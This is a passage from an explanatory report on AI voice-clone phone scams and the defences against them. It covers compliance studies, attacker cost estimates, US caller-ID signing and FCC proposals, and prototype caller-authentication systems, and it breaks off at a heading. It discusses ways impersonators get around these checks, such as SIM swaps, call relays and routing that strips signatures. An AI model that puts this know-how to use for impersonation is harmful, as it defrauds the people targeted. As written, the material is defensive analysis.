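ViKing's callers posed as colleagues and business contacts. Heiding and colleagues included a scenario about the police and a grandmother, alongside fake account problems, a request for a donation and a sister in distress. Each of the 4,100 participants heard or read one example and said whether they would comply.

Overall, 16.5% said they would or might comply. The share reached 36% for the call from the sister, whose voice was cloned. The odds of compliance were about three times as high for the police scenario and five times as high for the sister's call as for a credit card scam. The sister's call differed from the others in both story and voice, so the comparison can't show how much the cloning contributed.

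The 16.5% could be too low, because it comes from statements about a recording and people may comply more readily than they expect, as the Hofling experiment suggested. It could also be too high, because it includes people who were unsure, many of whom might have hung up.

Participants' ratings of the caller's persuasiveness predicted compliance better than their ratings of how human the voice sounded. Heiding and colleagues conclude that the message matters more than a perfect voice. This is plausible, but the persuasiveness ratings partly reflect willingness to comply, since people who feel inclined to comply will naturally describe the caller as persuasive.

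Figueiredo and colleagues estimate that AI calls would cost an attacker about $0.39 per attempt, or between $0.50 and $1.16 per success, depending on how well warned the targets were. Even the strongest warning in their experiment therefore only slightly more than doubled the attacker's cost per success.

Heiding and colleagues estimate that the three most profitable of the six voice systems would earn a scammer $1 to $3 an hour, while a human caller on US wages would lose $27 an hour. Many scam operations, such as those using forced labour in Southeast Asia, pay far less than US wages, so the voice systems' advantage over existing human callers is probably smaller.

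By one estimate, an attacker would need 226 to 655 days of continuous calling to recover about $16,000 in development costs. That estimate is for one call at a time. An operator who ran a hundred copies at once would need between two and seven days, if there were enough people to call.

### Cues that survive automation

Some people who disbelieved the recorded tax calls at Arizona State University in 2017 gave accent as a reason. Accent has little value for detecting AI voices, because an impersonator can choose one in the settings of a commercial service, as Lavan and colleagues did with British, American, Australian and Indian accents. It was never good evidence, because real officials have all kinds of accents. It may still help someone who knows how a particular person speaks. In the study by Barrington and colleagues, the listeners who were best at matching voices mentioned accents more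 often than the worst did.

Grammar has become a less useful cue in written contacts. *Evaluating Large Language Models Ability to Automate* (Heiding and colleagues, 2026) compared phishing emails written by human experts with those written by AI. Recipients clicked on 54% of each kind, compared with 12% of a control group of emails. Adding human help to the AI raised its click rate only to 56%.

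The content of a message is harder to disguise than its style, because the sender of a fluent phishing email still has to ask the reader to click. In the same study, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a language model, detected 97% of the phishing emails in a larger collection with no false positives.

Hesitation and emotion misled listeners in the experiment by Bhatti and colleagues, and breathing appears to be no better as a cue. In the study by Barrington and colleagues, the listeners who did worst relied on breathing as much as on inflection. Many listeners also mentioned background noise, but no significant difference in noise between the real and cloned recordings affected their performance.

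An impersonator can remove all of these signs but still has to make the request, so a rule about what never to give away can still be used however good the voice is. In the ViKing experiment, participants disclosed information less often when they were told what not to reveal, even though the AI caller stayed the same.

A rule against reading out passwords has to apply to familiar voices too. An employee who refuses strangers but makes an exception for the director is protected against a generic AI voice but not against a clone of the director's voice.

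A missing proof of identity is also still evidence of a fake when AI makes the call, because a better voice does not help a caller produce a secret key or answer on the authority's published number. This conclusion comes from how such checks work, not from the experiments, none of which gave participants a way to authenticate the caller. As the earlier figures on enrolment showed, missing proof is good evidence of a fake only where genuine callers can normally supply it. For an ordinary phone call, that depends first on what the telephone network can verify about the number.

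## Signed caller ID on the telephone network

US phone companies must digitally sign the calling number on calls that start on internet-based networks. The signing framework, STIR/SHAKEN, addresses the second question about the invented police call, which is whether it comes from the number shown. When it works, the recipient's phone company learns which company put the call on the network and how much that company knows about the caller's right to use the number.

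### Signatures and certificates

A digital signature relies on two mathematically linked keys. The signer keeps the private key secret and publishes the public key. Software uses the private key and the message to compute the signature, a long number that fits only that message. Anyone can use the public key to check that the signature and message match. If someone changes a single digit of the message, the check fails, and nobody can feasibly produce a valid new signature without the private key. Anyone can still read the signed message.

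A successful check proves only that the signer held a particular private key. To learn whose key it is, the recipient needs a certificate, a digital document in which a trusted organisation confirms that a public key belongs to a named company. The organisation signs the certificate with its own key.

The FCC's *Call Authentication Trust Anchor* (2026), a notice of proposed rules from May, describes who issues certificates in the United States. An industry-run governance authority sets the policies. The company iconectiv vets phone companies and gives a token to each one it approves. The phone company then presents the token to one of 11 certification authorities to get a certificate. Certificates expire, and phone companies need a valid token each time they renew.

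According to the governance authority's own report, STI-GA (2026), more than 1,900 companies were taking part by the end of 2025. Certificates normally belong to phone companies, not their customers, so a police station usually has no key of its own and depends on its phone company to vouch for its number.

### One call, step by step

Suppose a real sergeant rings the woman from a desk phone at the station.

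1. The station's phone company considers what it knows about the customer and the number, and chooses attestation level A, B or C.
2. It writes a short record containing the calling number, the number called, the time and the level, and signs it with its private key.
3. It attaches the signed record to the message that sets up the call, along with the location of its certificate.
4. Any companies in between pass the record along with the call.
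5. The woman's phone company fetches the certificate, checks that an approved authority issued it, and verifies the signature.
6. It then decides whether to let the call through, label it or block it.

The signature covers the time of the call and the number called, so an impersonator cannot reuse one from an old call. The old signature would be out of date or made for a call to a different number.

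The caller's phone company signs the call before anyone speaks, so the signature is equally valid whether the voice is a real sergeant's, a clone or an AI caller's. The recipient does not see the attestation level (A, B or C), but the recipient's phone company may show a tick or the word "verified". It can also use the level in software that decides which calls to block or mark as spam.

### What A, B and C assert

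The industry standard defines the three levels as follows:

- **A, full attestation.** The signing company put the call on the internet-based network, has a direct, authenticated relationship with its customer and can identify that customer, and has verified that the customer is associated with the number.
- **B, partial attestation.** The company put the call on the network and knows its customer, but has not verified the customer's association with the number.
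- **C, gateway attestation.** The company has no relationship with the caller, for example because it received the call from abroad. The standard also allows a C when a company cannot meet the conditions for A or B.

A company that gives a call an A vouches for the customer's right to use the number, but not for the customer's honesty or official position. The FCC fact sheet *Improving Verification and Presentation of Caller Identification Information* (2025) acknowledges that the framework can help consumers spot a spoofed number but does not tell them who is calling. The customer may also be a reseller, and the signing company may know nothing about the people who buy service from that reseller.

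The table shows the level that a careful company would probably give to different versions of the police call.

| Who rings the woman | Number displayed | Likely level |
|---|---|---|
| Sergeant at his desk | Police station's | A |
| Detective using another company's calling service | Police station's | B, unless that company has verified his right to the number |
| Impersonator who rents a number | His own | A |
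| Impersonator who has taken over the sergeant's mobile service | Sergeant's | A |
| Impersonator calling through a foreign company | Police station's | C, added where the call enters the United States |

An A attestation is most useful when the target already knows the number. If the screen shows the police station's published number and the phone company assigned the A correctly, the call came from the station's line or from someone who has taken it over. An A on an unfamiliar number doesn't show whether the caller is a police officer.

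### How many calls arrive signed

TransNexus, which sells call-signing and robocall-prevention software, reports in *STIR/SHAKEN statistics from August 2026* (2026) that 54.8% of calls still had a signature when they reached the recipient's phone company, the highest share it has recorded. Level A signatures accounted for 33.8% of calls, level B for 5.7% and level C for 8.0%. These add up to only 47.5%, and TransNexus does not explain the 7.3-point difference from the total. In June, about 48.8% of calls had a signature and 30.8% had one at level A, judging by the increases given in *STIR/SHAKEN statistics from July 2026* (2026).

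Before it rose, the share of calls arriving with a signature fell from 49% in October 2024 to 38% in September 2025, TransNexus told the FCC. It fell even though more than 550 companies joined the framework during 2025, most of them between June and September, after the FCC required phone companies to sign with their own certificates. STI-GA nevertheless wrote that the percentage of signed calls "continues to increase". That may be true of calls when they start, but not of the calls TransNexus saw arriving for most of that year.

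These figures cover only the calls that one vendor's customers receive from other phone companies, so they may not be typical of the country. TNS, another vendor, reports a gap in signed traffic between the largest carriers and smaller ones, so the result depends on which carriers are in the sample.

The sample has also changed. TransNexus' *STIR/SHAKEN statistics from October 2025* (2025) drew on "well over a hundred" phone companies, whereas TransNexus' *STIR/SHAKEN statistics from February 2026* (2026) and the July and August reports drew on "hundreds". Some of the rise since last autumn may therefore come from new customers rather than better signing.

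About 45% of calls arrive unsigned, so a missing signature is weak evidence that a call is fake, as is the missing proof in the earlier enrolment example.

### Robocalls with valid signatures

Robocalls are automated calls, usually with a recorded or artificial voice. TransNexus publishes the share of calls at each level that its software identifies as robocalls. The last column below combines those shares with the number of calls at each level.

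| Level, August 2026 | Share of all calls | Robocalls among calls at this level | Share of signed robocalls (calculated) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 33.8% | 1.6% | 39% |
| B | 5.7% | 3.8% | 16% |
| C | 8.0% | 7.8% | 45% |

The level gives some indication of whether a call is a robocall. Compared with all calls in the table, the odds were about half as high at level A and nearly three times as high at level C. But these ratios do not measure impersonation, because some robocalls are lawful reminders and a fraudster who dials by hand makes no robocalls.

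Tracebacks, in which investigators follow a suspicious call back to its source, give a rough idea of what share of all robocalls carry a signature, which the monthly figures do not show. ZipDX, a company that analyses illegal calls, told the FCC that the originating company had signed the call in about 65% of tracebacks. Numeracle, which sells caller identity services, put the share of illegal calls with an A-level attestation at 48%.

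Many of those A's may be correct, because someone who rents a number has a right to it even if they use it for illegal sales calls. The signature then helps investigators find the company that carried the calls but does not warn the recipient.

Phone companies also sometimes vouch for numbers they have not checked. In 2024 the FCC found that Lingo Telecom had given an A-level attestation to 3,978 spoofed robocalls that imitated President Biden's voice. Lingo had relied on a general assurance from its customer that the customer was entitled to use the numbers.

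The evidence closest to authority impersonation comes from the American Bankers Association, which analysed 12,900 calls that illegally spoofed the numbers of 47 large banks, retailers and healthcare providers. More than half had an A or a B. This combined figure makes the problem hard to judge, because a B means that the phone company has not verified the number, so a spoofed call can properly receive one.

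Figures that TNS gave the FCC are clearer evidence of carelessness. In the first half of 2025, certain top-tier carriers gave an A attestation to about 8% of their calls from invalid numbers, and other carriers gave one to 57% of theirs. All of those attestations were wrong, because no caller can have a right to use an invalid number.

Twenty-five carriers accounted for 80% of the illegal calls that ZipDX analysed. TransNexus ranks signing companies by the share of their signed calls that are robocalls. It found that the top ten gave an A attestation to 98.6% of their calls in July 2026 but only 71% in August, so one month's figure doesn't reliably show how such companies behave.

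Even a careful phone company can lack the information to confirm that a caller is entitled to use a number. A business may get its numbers from one phone company and make its calls through another, which cannot easily tell whether the numbers belong to the business. A similar problem arises with resellers when the company that signs the call has no contact with the person making it.

The governance authority, STI-GA, can revoke the token of a company that misuses its certificates. However, the revocations it counted for 2025 were mostly for administrative reasons. In 99 cases the company had not paid its fees, and in another 99 it had not supplied required financial data. Seven more companies faced revocation after the FCC removed them from its Robocall Mitigation Database, where phone companies must be listed before others may accept their calls.

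### Where signatures disappear

The signature travels in the message that sets up an internet call. Older telephone equipment cannot carry it, so a single older segment anywhere on the route removes it. If the call later returns to the internet, another company can sign it, but only at level C, because that company does not know the caller. A genuine call from a police station can therefore arrive unsigned or with only a level C signature.

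Phone companies often choose the cheapest route, which may include older equipment where calls lose their signatures. TransNexus told the FCC that such routing explained at least part of the fall in signed calls during 2025. ACA International, which represents debt collectors, and other groups say that scammers' calls are deliberately sent over these routes to remove their signatures. The fall in TransNexus' figures does not show how often that happens, because signatures are lost whether a route is chosen for that purpose or for its price.

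Calls from abroad may arrive in the United States unsigned. If such a call displays a US number and continues over the internet, the company that receives it into the country must sign it. That company usually knows only which foreign company delivered the call, so it gives the call a C.

In its 2025 report to Congress on the framework's efficacy, as cited in the May notice, the FCC found that companies use attestation levels to decide whether to block or label calls, and that improper levels make those decisions less accurate. TransNexus' *Comments on STIR/SHAKEN efficacy* summarises what companies and other organisations told the FCC for that review. Eight blamed older network segments for weakening the framework, and five blamed improper A-level attestations. In its May announcement, the FCC (2026) called the framework effective "when consistently and properly implemented" but said that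 not all companies were implementing it that way.

### What the FCC has proposed

Since April 2025 the FCC has proposed four sets of changes that address these weaknesses.

The FCC (2025) began with older networks, proposing to require companies to authenticate caller ID on them in some other way. Fewer genuine calls would then arrive unauthenticated, but if each kind of network used a different method, the networks would also need a way to pass the result from one to the next.

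In October 2025 the FCC (2025) proposed that phone companies that show a customer that a number is unlikely to be spoofed should also have to show a verified name for the caller. Originating companies would have to take "reasonable measures" to verify the caller's identity, according to the law firm Wiley's *FCC Proposes Tougher Standards for Call Labeling and Foreign Originated Calls*. Calls from abroad would be marked as foreign.

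A verified name would help answer the third question, whether the caller is the person or body he claims to be. An impersonator with a rented number could still get an A, but the screen would show the name under which he rented it, not the police station's. This protection depends on the originating company's checks. The Cloud Communications Alliance's *Summary of Caller Identification Further Notice* says that the industry standard for sending such names works only on internet-based networks. Older equipment would therefore remove the name along with the signature.

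The FCC made its proposal on customer checks in April 2026, in *Advanced Methods to Target and Eliminate Unlawful Robocalls* (2026). Phone companies already have a general duty to know their customers. The FCC asks which details they should collect and verify for new customers and when existing customers renew. Bode (2026), writing for the news site Techdirt, lists the proposed minimum as a name, a physical address, a government-issued identification number and another telephone number.

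The May 2026 notice deals with upstream providers, the companies from which a phone company accepts calls. Consumer advocates described to the FCC how one such company, SK Teleco, kept sending scam calls through other networks even though repeated tracebacks had identified it to them. The proposed rules would require every phone company to:

- collect information about each upstream provider, including its owners and any recent investigations;
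- review whether the provider complies with FCC rules;
- verify the information;
- monitor the provider's traffic and practices;
- refuse or end service when the evidence shows that the provider is a source of illegal calls.

The same notice would write the three attestation levels into federal rules. A customer's general promise to use only its own numbers, which was enough for Lingo, would no longer justify an A. The notice would also bar companies from deliberately sending a call over older equipment when an internet route is available. They would have to block unsigned internet calls that display North American numbers, except public safety calls and calls from abroad at the point of entry.

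None of the four proposals appears to have become a binding rule by early December 2026. The FCC's *Improving the Effectiveness of the Robocall Mitigation Database* (2026), issued in July, still treated the customer checks and upstream requirements as proposals, and added further proposals on who may enter or stay in the database. The upstream rules would take effect at least twelve months after the final version is published.

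On 19 November the FCC voted to bar several Chinese telecom firms from getting US phone numbers directly (Phillips, 2026, *Fed up with robocalls?*). Internet phone companies that want direct access to numbers will also need new national security certifications (Telecompaper, *FCC adopts new robocall rules; allows prisons to jam mobile phones*). These rules may keep some bad companies from getting numbers, but they do not identify the caller to the recipient.

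The FCC can also remove companies from the database under its existing rules. In September it removed 14 and gave the rest of the industry two days to start blocking their calls (FCC, 2026).

### Objections and the FCC's answers

TNS objects to using an A to trigger a verified name while so many A's are wrong, because a scammer's call could then gain a convincing name as well as a tick. The FCC's May proposal tries to address this by making an A harder to get. A company would have to complete the required checks on its customer or upstream provider before giving an A or a B. Numeracle doubts that these checks will be reliable, because originating companies earn money from the calls they are supposed to question. The FCC acknowledges that incentive and proposes to make other companies responsible for checking originating companies and cutting them off.

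Some companies worry about the burden of signing. In 2023 the trade association INCOMPAS argued that many resellers could not obtain the company code they need to get a token. The FCC replies that it knows of no real barrier. Its staff found 338 database entries claiming an exemption for companies unable to get a token, but 272 gave a reason that belongs to a different exemption. The FCC also expects little extra work for companies in the middle of a call's route, because many already have the equipment to sign.

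ATIS, the industry body that publishes the technical standards, cautioned in a related proceeding that "standards are not a proxy for regulations". The FCC thinks this standard is suitable because the industry already supports and has invested heavily in it. But the FCC also asks whether fixed rules could cause problems if the levels change.

The FCC's approach to vetting is also stricter for upstream providers than for ordinary customers. The FCC defends the difference by noting that the database held 10,872 companies in April 2026, while the country had 471 million retail phone connections in 2024. Checking the companies is more practical, but an impersonator who opened an account with a respectable company would go unnoticed unless that company also checked its customers.

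Convo, which provides video relay calls for deaf people, says its phone company plans to give its users' legitimate calls a C-level attestation, which could lead other companies to block them or label them as spam. The FCC has not settled how the rules should apply to relay services and is asking whether those services need an exemption.

The customer checks have also drawn privacy objections. In August, Bode reported that 16 groups opposed the plan, which would make it harder to buy a phone without identifying oneself. In the May notice, the FCC promises not to require companies to collect and share sensitive data without safeguards. That promise does not fully answer the objection, because people who need anonymity lose it as soon as the company records who they are.

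### Blocking calls at the border

Finland uses a simpler check on foreign calls. Its regulator, Traficom, requires operators to block calls from abroad that falsely display Finnish numbers. Operators still have to let through some calls from abroad with Finnish numbers, such as those from Finnish customers roaming in another country. The measure suits the calls that Europol's paper described, which come from abroad but appear local.

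An operator can apply this check where the call enters the country, without needing a signature from the foreign company or the cooperation of every company on the route. The check does not stop an impersonator who calls from inside Finland or displays a foreign number. It can also block legitimate calls, such as those from a foreign call centre that displays the number of the Finnish company it works for, unless the operator can recognise them.

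The FCC's proposed "foreign" mark would leave the decision about a call from abroad to the recipient, and the FCC does not propose to block every such call that is unsigned. The mark would be weak evidence against a caller who claims to be from a bank, since real banks use foreign call centres. It would be strong evidence against a caller who claims to be a local police officer, since real officers hardly ever call from another country.

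Signatures can also cross borders. In 2025 STI-GA worked on letting phone companies in Canada and elsewhere validate US signatures automatically, and it now has a process for vetting foreign authorities that want their signatures checked in the United States. A foreign signature would preserve more information about a call than a C attestation does, but US recipients would then depend on how carefully foreign phone companies check their customers. End-to-end caller authentication avoids that dependence because the two callers' own devices exchange the proof.

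## End-to-end caller authentication in the laboratory

Researchers have built working prototypes of end-to-end caller authentication, mostly under laboratory conditions. The designs differ in what they prove and how they transmit the proof.

### Challenge and response

Suppose a bank and a customer agree on a secret key when she opens her account. Her phone stores one copy and the bank's calling system stores the other. Months later, the bank calls her.

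1. Her phone picks a random number, the challenge, and sends it to the caller.
2. The bank's system combines the challenge with its copy of the key to compute a code, and sends back the code. The key never leaves the bank.
3. Her phone computes a code from the same challenge and its own copy of the key.
4. It compares the two codes. If they match, the system at the other end has the key.

The calculation is usually an HMAC, or hash-based message authentication code:

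code = HMAC(key, challenge)

Anyone with the key can compute the code almost instantly, but nobody without it has a practical way to predict the code, even after seeing the codes for many earlier challenges.

A perfect clone of a bank employee's voice fails this test because the voice plays no part in the calculation. A recording of an earlier genuine call also fails, because its code was calculated for the earlier challenge. With 64 random bits there are about 18 quintillion possible challenges, so the phone will practically never repeat one unless its random numbers are faulty.

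Authentication can also work without a shared key. The caller signs the challenge with a private key, much as a phone company signs a calling number, and the recipient checks the signature against a certificate, which someone has to issue.

### Sending the proof as sound

*AuthLoop* (Reaves, Blue and Traynor, 2016) sends proof of the caller's identity through the voice channel, because not every phone has a data connection during a call. Software at each end acts as a modem, turning data into sound and back. It runs a slimmed-down version of TLS, the protocol web browsers use to check that they have reached a bank's real site. AuthLoop takes about 9 seconds, whereas standard TLS would take about 97 over a voice channel.

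Reaves and colleagues chose sound partly because it requires no changes to the core of any telephone network, but it means the proof can start only after the recipient has answered. Only the organisation proves its identity, as on most websites. That would be enough for the woman in the invented police call, because she needs to know whether the police are calling, and they can establish who she is later.

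### Using a data connection

The same research group then designed *AuthentiCall* (Reaves, Blue and colleagues, 2017), a faster system for phones that do have a data connection. It sends authentication data over the internet while the conversation travels over the telephone network.

Each user enrols by showing that they control their phone number, and receives a certificate for it. When one user calls another, a central server passes messages between the two phones. Each phone sends its certificate, a fresh random value and a signature. The phones also agree on a new secret key for that call, and each sends an HMAC to confirm that it has the key. The exchange adds between 1 and 1.41 seconds and finishes before the recipient answers, so she can ignore a call that displays her bank's number but has not been authenticated.

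Authenticating a caller at the start of a call doesn't show that the same party is still speaking a minute later, so AuthentiCall has each phone compute a short digest of every second of speech and compares the digests over the data connection. An ordinary digital fingerprint would be useless because telephone networks re-encode the sound, which changes its bits even in an honest call. AuthentiCall's digests tolerate this. Reaves and colleagues found that normal call processing changed 10–20% of a digest's bits, whereas substituted speech changed 48% on average, about the difference expected between two unrelated recordings.

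The system detected 99% of tampered audio, and a typical user would see a false alarm about once every six years. It would not detect a voice clone played from the certified phone, because the digests show only that the audio was not changed after the other phone sent it.

AuthentiCall's main drawback is its central server. The server cannot read or forge the messages as long as the certificate issuer is honest. But AuthentiCall can issue its own certificates, and a dishonest or hacked operator could then certify an impostor.

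### Ringing the number back automatically

A person who doubts a displayed number can hang up and call the number back. *Spoofing Against Spoofing* (Wang, Delavar and colleagues, 2023) describes a design called Caller ID Verification that automates this check without certificates or keys.

The recipient's phone holds the incoming call and dials the displayed number. It sends four random digits in place of its own caller ID and hangs up before anyone answers, so the challenge arrives as a missed call, free of charge. The caller's phone reads the digits and returns them as keypad tones on the original call. The recipient's phone rings only after this exchange, with a label that shows whether the number is verified.

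An impersonator who displays the police station's number never sees the digits, because the missed call goes to the station. He has a 1 in 10,000 chance of guessing them. The risk to one target is small, but an operator who placed 10,000 AI calls a day would get about one false "verified" label daily. A longer challenge would fix this, and Wang and colleagues found that extra digits added hardly any delay between two internet phones.

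The design also allows for legitimate mismatches between the phone used and the number displayed. A doctor who calls from her mobile but displays the surgery's number can pass if the surgery's phone system forwards the challenge to her.

The quickest version took 4.7 seconds between internet phones. Calls between two landlines took about 13 seconds, calls between two mobiles about 20, and the slowest combination 29. Much of the delay came from limits on what the researchers could program on ordinary phones, so telephone companies could probably run the check faster in their own networks.

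The check begins only if the caller's phone signals that it supports the system, and an impersonator can omit the signal. His call then arrives as "not verified", just like calls from genuine callers who haven't adopted the system. A customer can avoid this problem for her own bank by saving its number as one that supports the check, so that her phone always runs it.

An earlier design, CEIVE, also rang the number back but needed no cooperation from the caller. It inferred from the network's behaviour whether the caller was really using that number. Wang and colleagues report that its accuracy varied between telephone companies.

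The idea is still under development. *Caller-ID Vouching and Vetting (CIDVV)* (Anderson, Berkson and Askew, 2026) proposes that the recipient's system make two very short calls to the displayed number. The caller's system must decline one and answer the other with "busy", which it does only if it has a record of a current call to that recipient. The paper describes passing this test as strong evidence that the caller controls the number, but not "absolute identity assurance". An impersonator who rents a number, or takes one over through a SIM swap, would pass both this test and Caller ID Verification.

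### Hiding the exchange in speech

CallShield, built by Rabhi and colleagues, hides the exchange in the conversation as a watermark that is meant to be inaudible. It needs no internet connection and plays no modem tones. A neural network adds a faint pattern representing a 0 or a 1 to each 40-millisecond slice of speech, which gives a speed of 25 bits per second. A second network at the other end decodes the pattern.

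The caller's phone sends a start signal. The recipient's phone replies with a challenge made up of a 64-bit random number and a 64-bit session identifier. The caller's phone returns a 128-bit code, and the recipient's phone confirms success with a finish signal.

If the finish signal is as short as the 8-bit start signal, the four messages together contain 272 bits, which would take about 11 seconds to send. In practice, CallShield sends four times as many bits.

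| Message | Travels in the speech of | Bits of content | Bits sent | Time at 25 bits per second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | Caller | 8 | 46 | 1.8 s |
| Challenge | Recipient | 128 | 526 | 21.0 s |
| Response | Caller | 128 | 526 | 21.0 s |
| Finish | Recipient | 8 | 46 | 1.8 s |
| Total | | 272 | 1,144 | 45.8 s |

Fifteen of the bits in each message form a fixed pattern that marks where the message begins, and most of the rest are for error correction. At the normal watermark strength, the receiving phone read 92% of the bits correctly on clean audio. A single wrong bit ruins the code, and if errors occurred at random, a 128-bit message would arrive intact only about once in 43,000 attempts.

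CallShield therefore expands each 128-bit message to 511 bits so that the receiver can correct up to 55 wrong bits. An 8% error rate produces about 41 wrong bits per message on average, so random errors would make only about 1% of messages impossible to correct.

Real errors come in clusters, and many failures occurred during silences, long low-pitched vowels or steady background noise, which leave little sound to hide the watermark. On clean audio, 86% of authentications succeeded at the first attempt. When an attempt fails, CallShield resends only the part that failed, with a stronger watermark each time. The success rate with these retries reached 99.2% on clean audio and at least 95% under the common distortions tested, and no impostor without the key passed.

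An authentication that succeeded at the first attempt took 54.8 seconds. This includes nine seconds, not shown in the table, of fixed delays that help the two phones align their messages. Rabhi and colleagues give an average of 63 seconds, but this matches their mean for authentications that needed three attempts. Most calls on a clear line should therefore take about 55 seconds. The slowest authentication took 106 seconds.

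How strongly a failed check suggests a fake caller depends on these success rates. Suppose every genuine caller in the earlier example of 900 genuine and 100 fake contacts has CallShield. At a 99.2% success rate, about 7 genuine callers fail, and 93% of the callers who fail are fake, compared with 69% at the 95% rate assumed earlier.

Performance on real phone calls is less certain. Rabhi and colleagues used recorded telephone conversations and a simulated line, and the retry tests distorted only a fifth of each message. They used filters to imitate the frequency limits of telephone codecs, but did not list a mobile codec among their distortions. Codecs discard detail that listeners won't miss, and an inaudible watermark consists of such detail. The evidence that people can't hear the watermark comes from software ratings of sound quality, not from listeners.

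### What a caller can get in a minute

CallShield produces its result during the conversation, when the target may already have disclosed sensitive information. Reading out a six-digit login code takes a few seconds, and a card number takes perhaps fifteen.

This problem is worse because the challenge travels in the recipient's speech. It takes 21 seconds to send, and the watermark is hard to read when she is silent. The check therefore works best if she talks, at a time when she should not tell the caller anything important.

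An impersonator could also exploit the wait. Rabhi and colleagues assume that the software is public, so anyone can send a valid start signal. The target's phone would begin a check that is bound to fail, but seeing "checking caller" in the meantime might reassure her. It would be safer for the phone to show "not verified" until the check succeeds.

Before ringing, the phone could also answer automatically and play recorded speech that carries the challenge. The target would not be exposed to the caller during the check, but every genuine caller would have to wait about a minute. AuthentiCall and Caller ID Verification already finish before the target answers, with much shorter delays.

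| Design | What it needs | What a pass proves | Added time | When the recipient learns the result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AuthLoop | Software at both ends, a certificate for the organisation | The organisation's system has the certified key | About 9 s | After answering |
| AuthentiCall | App, data connection, enrolment, central server | Both phones have keys certified for their numbers, and nobody has altered the speech | 1–1.41 s | Before answering |
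| Caller ID Verification | Support on both phones or in both networks | The caller can receive calls to the displayed number | 4.7–29 s | Before the phone rings |
| CallShield | Software on both phones, a key shared beforehand | The caller's device has the shared key | 55–106 s | During the conversation |

On these figures, AuthentiCall offers the most protection for the least delay, provided both phones have a data connection. However, Wang and colleagues, who designed a rival system, point out that the AuthLoop and AuthentiCall prototypes were not connected to telephone networks. Caller ID Verification ran on real landline, mobile and internet phones, so its slower times are better evidence of what users would experience.

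### Keys, devices and calls in progress

CallShield requires each pair of callers to agree on a key beforehand. A bank can arrange this when a customer opens an account, but a police force has no such opportunity with someone it has never dealt with. An agency that served ten million people would also have to store ten million keys, and a thief who copied them could impersonate the agency to all of those people. With certificates, the agency has only one private key to guard, and strangers can check its calls.

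Impersonators could also exploit the way keys are handed out. If agencies set up keys over the phone, an impersonator could call before the agency does and offer to "activate" the new protection. The target's phone would then verify the impersonator on every later call. The first exchange must therefore use a channel the target already has reason to trust.

None of these designs can protect a device that an attacker controls. Malicious software on the recipient's phone could display "verified" for any call or steal a key. An intruder in the bank's calling system could place authenticated calls without copying the key, because the system would compute the codes.

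Both CallShield and Caller ID Verification assume that attackers cannot interfere with the telephone network. Rabhi and colleagues exclude anyone who can hijack a call in progress. Someone who took over the line after the check would still be labelled "verified", because CallShield does not protect the rest of the conversation. AuthentiCall's speech digests address this danger.

A fresh challenge also cannot rule out a relay. Suppose an impersonator has taken over the customer's mobile number and rings her landline while the bank is calling the mobile. He could pass her challenge to the bank and the bank's answer back to her. CallShield's code covers only the random number and the session identifier, so it would not reveal that there were two calls. AuthentiCall's messages include the phone numbers, and its design goals cover attacks that use simultaneous calls.

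A SIM swap defeats Caller ID Verification, because the challenge goes to the criminal's phone. CallShield and AuthentiCall use a key stored on the victim's own phone. The key does not move with the number, so the criminal would still lack it. With AuthentiCall, however, he might be able to enrol again as the number's new holder, unless the service required more than proof that he controls the number.

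### Possession of a key is not authority

A successful check shows that a device with the right key is taking part in the call, but not who is using the device. If a fraud team shares one calling system, the check succeeds whether the caller is an honest employee, a dishonest one or someone outside the team using an unlocked computer.

The key's meaning depends on who issued it and what they checked. AuthentiCall's certificates confirm that a phone controls a number, so they help the woman only if she knows the number belongs to the police. A certificate naming the police force would answer the third of the four questions about her call. To show that the caller is a sergeant, the force would have to issue a credential for that office and cancel it when the sergeant left.

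Even then, the software does not show whether the sergeant is entitled to make the request, which is the fourth question. It could help if the credential also listed what its holder is allowed to do.

### A limited credential for an AI caller

Public bodies that use AI callers for honest purposes need such limits, because they are handing part of their authority to software. Hardman (2026), in *Verifiable Voice Protocol*, describes a way to do this with signed calls. It separates the accountable party, which has the right to use the phone number, from the system that signs each call on its behalf. Applied to a court that uses an AI caller to remind jurors of their dates, it would work as follows:

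1. The court assembles a file of digitally signed evidence of its legal identity and its right to the phone number.
2. It issues a credential to the AI calling service. The credential lets the service sign calls for the court, but only for reminders, during office hours and within the court's district.
3. For each call, the service signs a short record with both phone numbers, the time and the purpose, and a link to the court's file. The record expires within a minute, so nobody can reuse it later.
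4. The juror's phone or phone company verifies the signature and traces the service's authority back to the court. It confirms that nobody has revoked any of the evidence, and compares the call with the limits.

If the service misbehaves or the contract ends, the court revokes that one credential and keeps its number and its own keys. Hardman recommends giving the credential to a single narrow service instead of the whole organisation, because a narrow service needs fewer privileges. For an AI caller, it would also make sense to keep the key in separate signing software, so that someone who got the language model to reveal all the information it had would still not get the key.

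Hardman's draft mentions AI explicitly only in discussing who may answer an organisation's phone, but the evidence file has the same format for outgoing calls.

The limits apply to the purpose that the service declares, not to what the AI caller then says, so the court's AI caller could ask a juror for a payment and its credential would still be valid. But if the juror's screen read "County court: reminders only", she could see that the request breached procedure. She would not have to know the court's rules, as she does when she relies on the lists that agencies publish. Hardman's format also has a free-text field for the reason for the call, but he discourages its use because nobody can verify what the caller writes there.

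Older telephone equipment would remove the signed record, as it removes other call signatures. The proposal also has no official standing. It is an individual draft submitted to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops internet standards, and the March version expired in September 2026.

Most other work on credentials for AI agents concerns software that logs in to other software, but it faces the same problems. In February, the US standards agency NIST asked what counts as strong authentication for an AI agent and how organisations should issue, update and revoke its keys (*Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, 2026). NIST received more than 600 responses and plans a demonstration project, according to Identiverse's *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity*.

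*AI Agent Authentication and Authorization* (Kasselman, Lombardo and colleagues, 2026) argues for applying existing standards, such as OAuth, instead of inventing new ones. OAuth lets a user give a program limited access to an account without handing over the password. Another draft, the IETF's *Credential Delegation for AI Agents* (2026), counts several dozen proposals in this area and notes that no standard yet defines a portable, tamper-proof record of which agent used whose credential, and for what.

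Such a record would matter most when authority passes through several organisations. A court might hire a contractor that rents its AI caller from another company, and the juror's phone would have to verify every link. Reece (2026) warns in *Cross-Organizational Delegation for Workload and Agent Identity* that existing mechanisms suit a single organisation and a few steps of delegation, and do not adequately express or verify authority that crosses organisations. A court that wants to use an AI caller now could avoid much of this difficulty by issuing the credential directly to the service that places the calls.

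## Callbacks, code words and confirmation through official apps

The woman in the invented police call probably has no software that can check a cryptographic key, but she can hang up and ring the police herself. Relatives can agree on a secret word, and a bank's app can show whether the bank is really calling. People already use these checks, but the evidence for them is mainly usage figures, interviews and individual cases, which is weaker than the evidence from randomised trials of training.

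### How to ring an authority back

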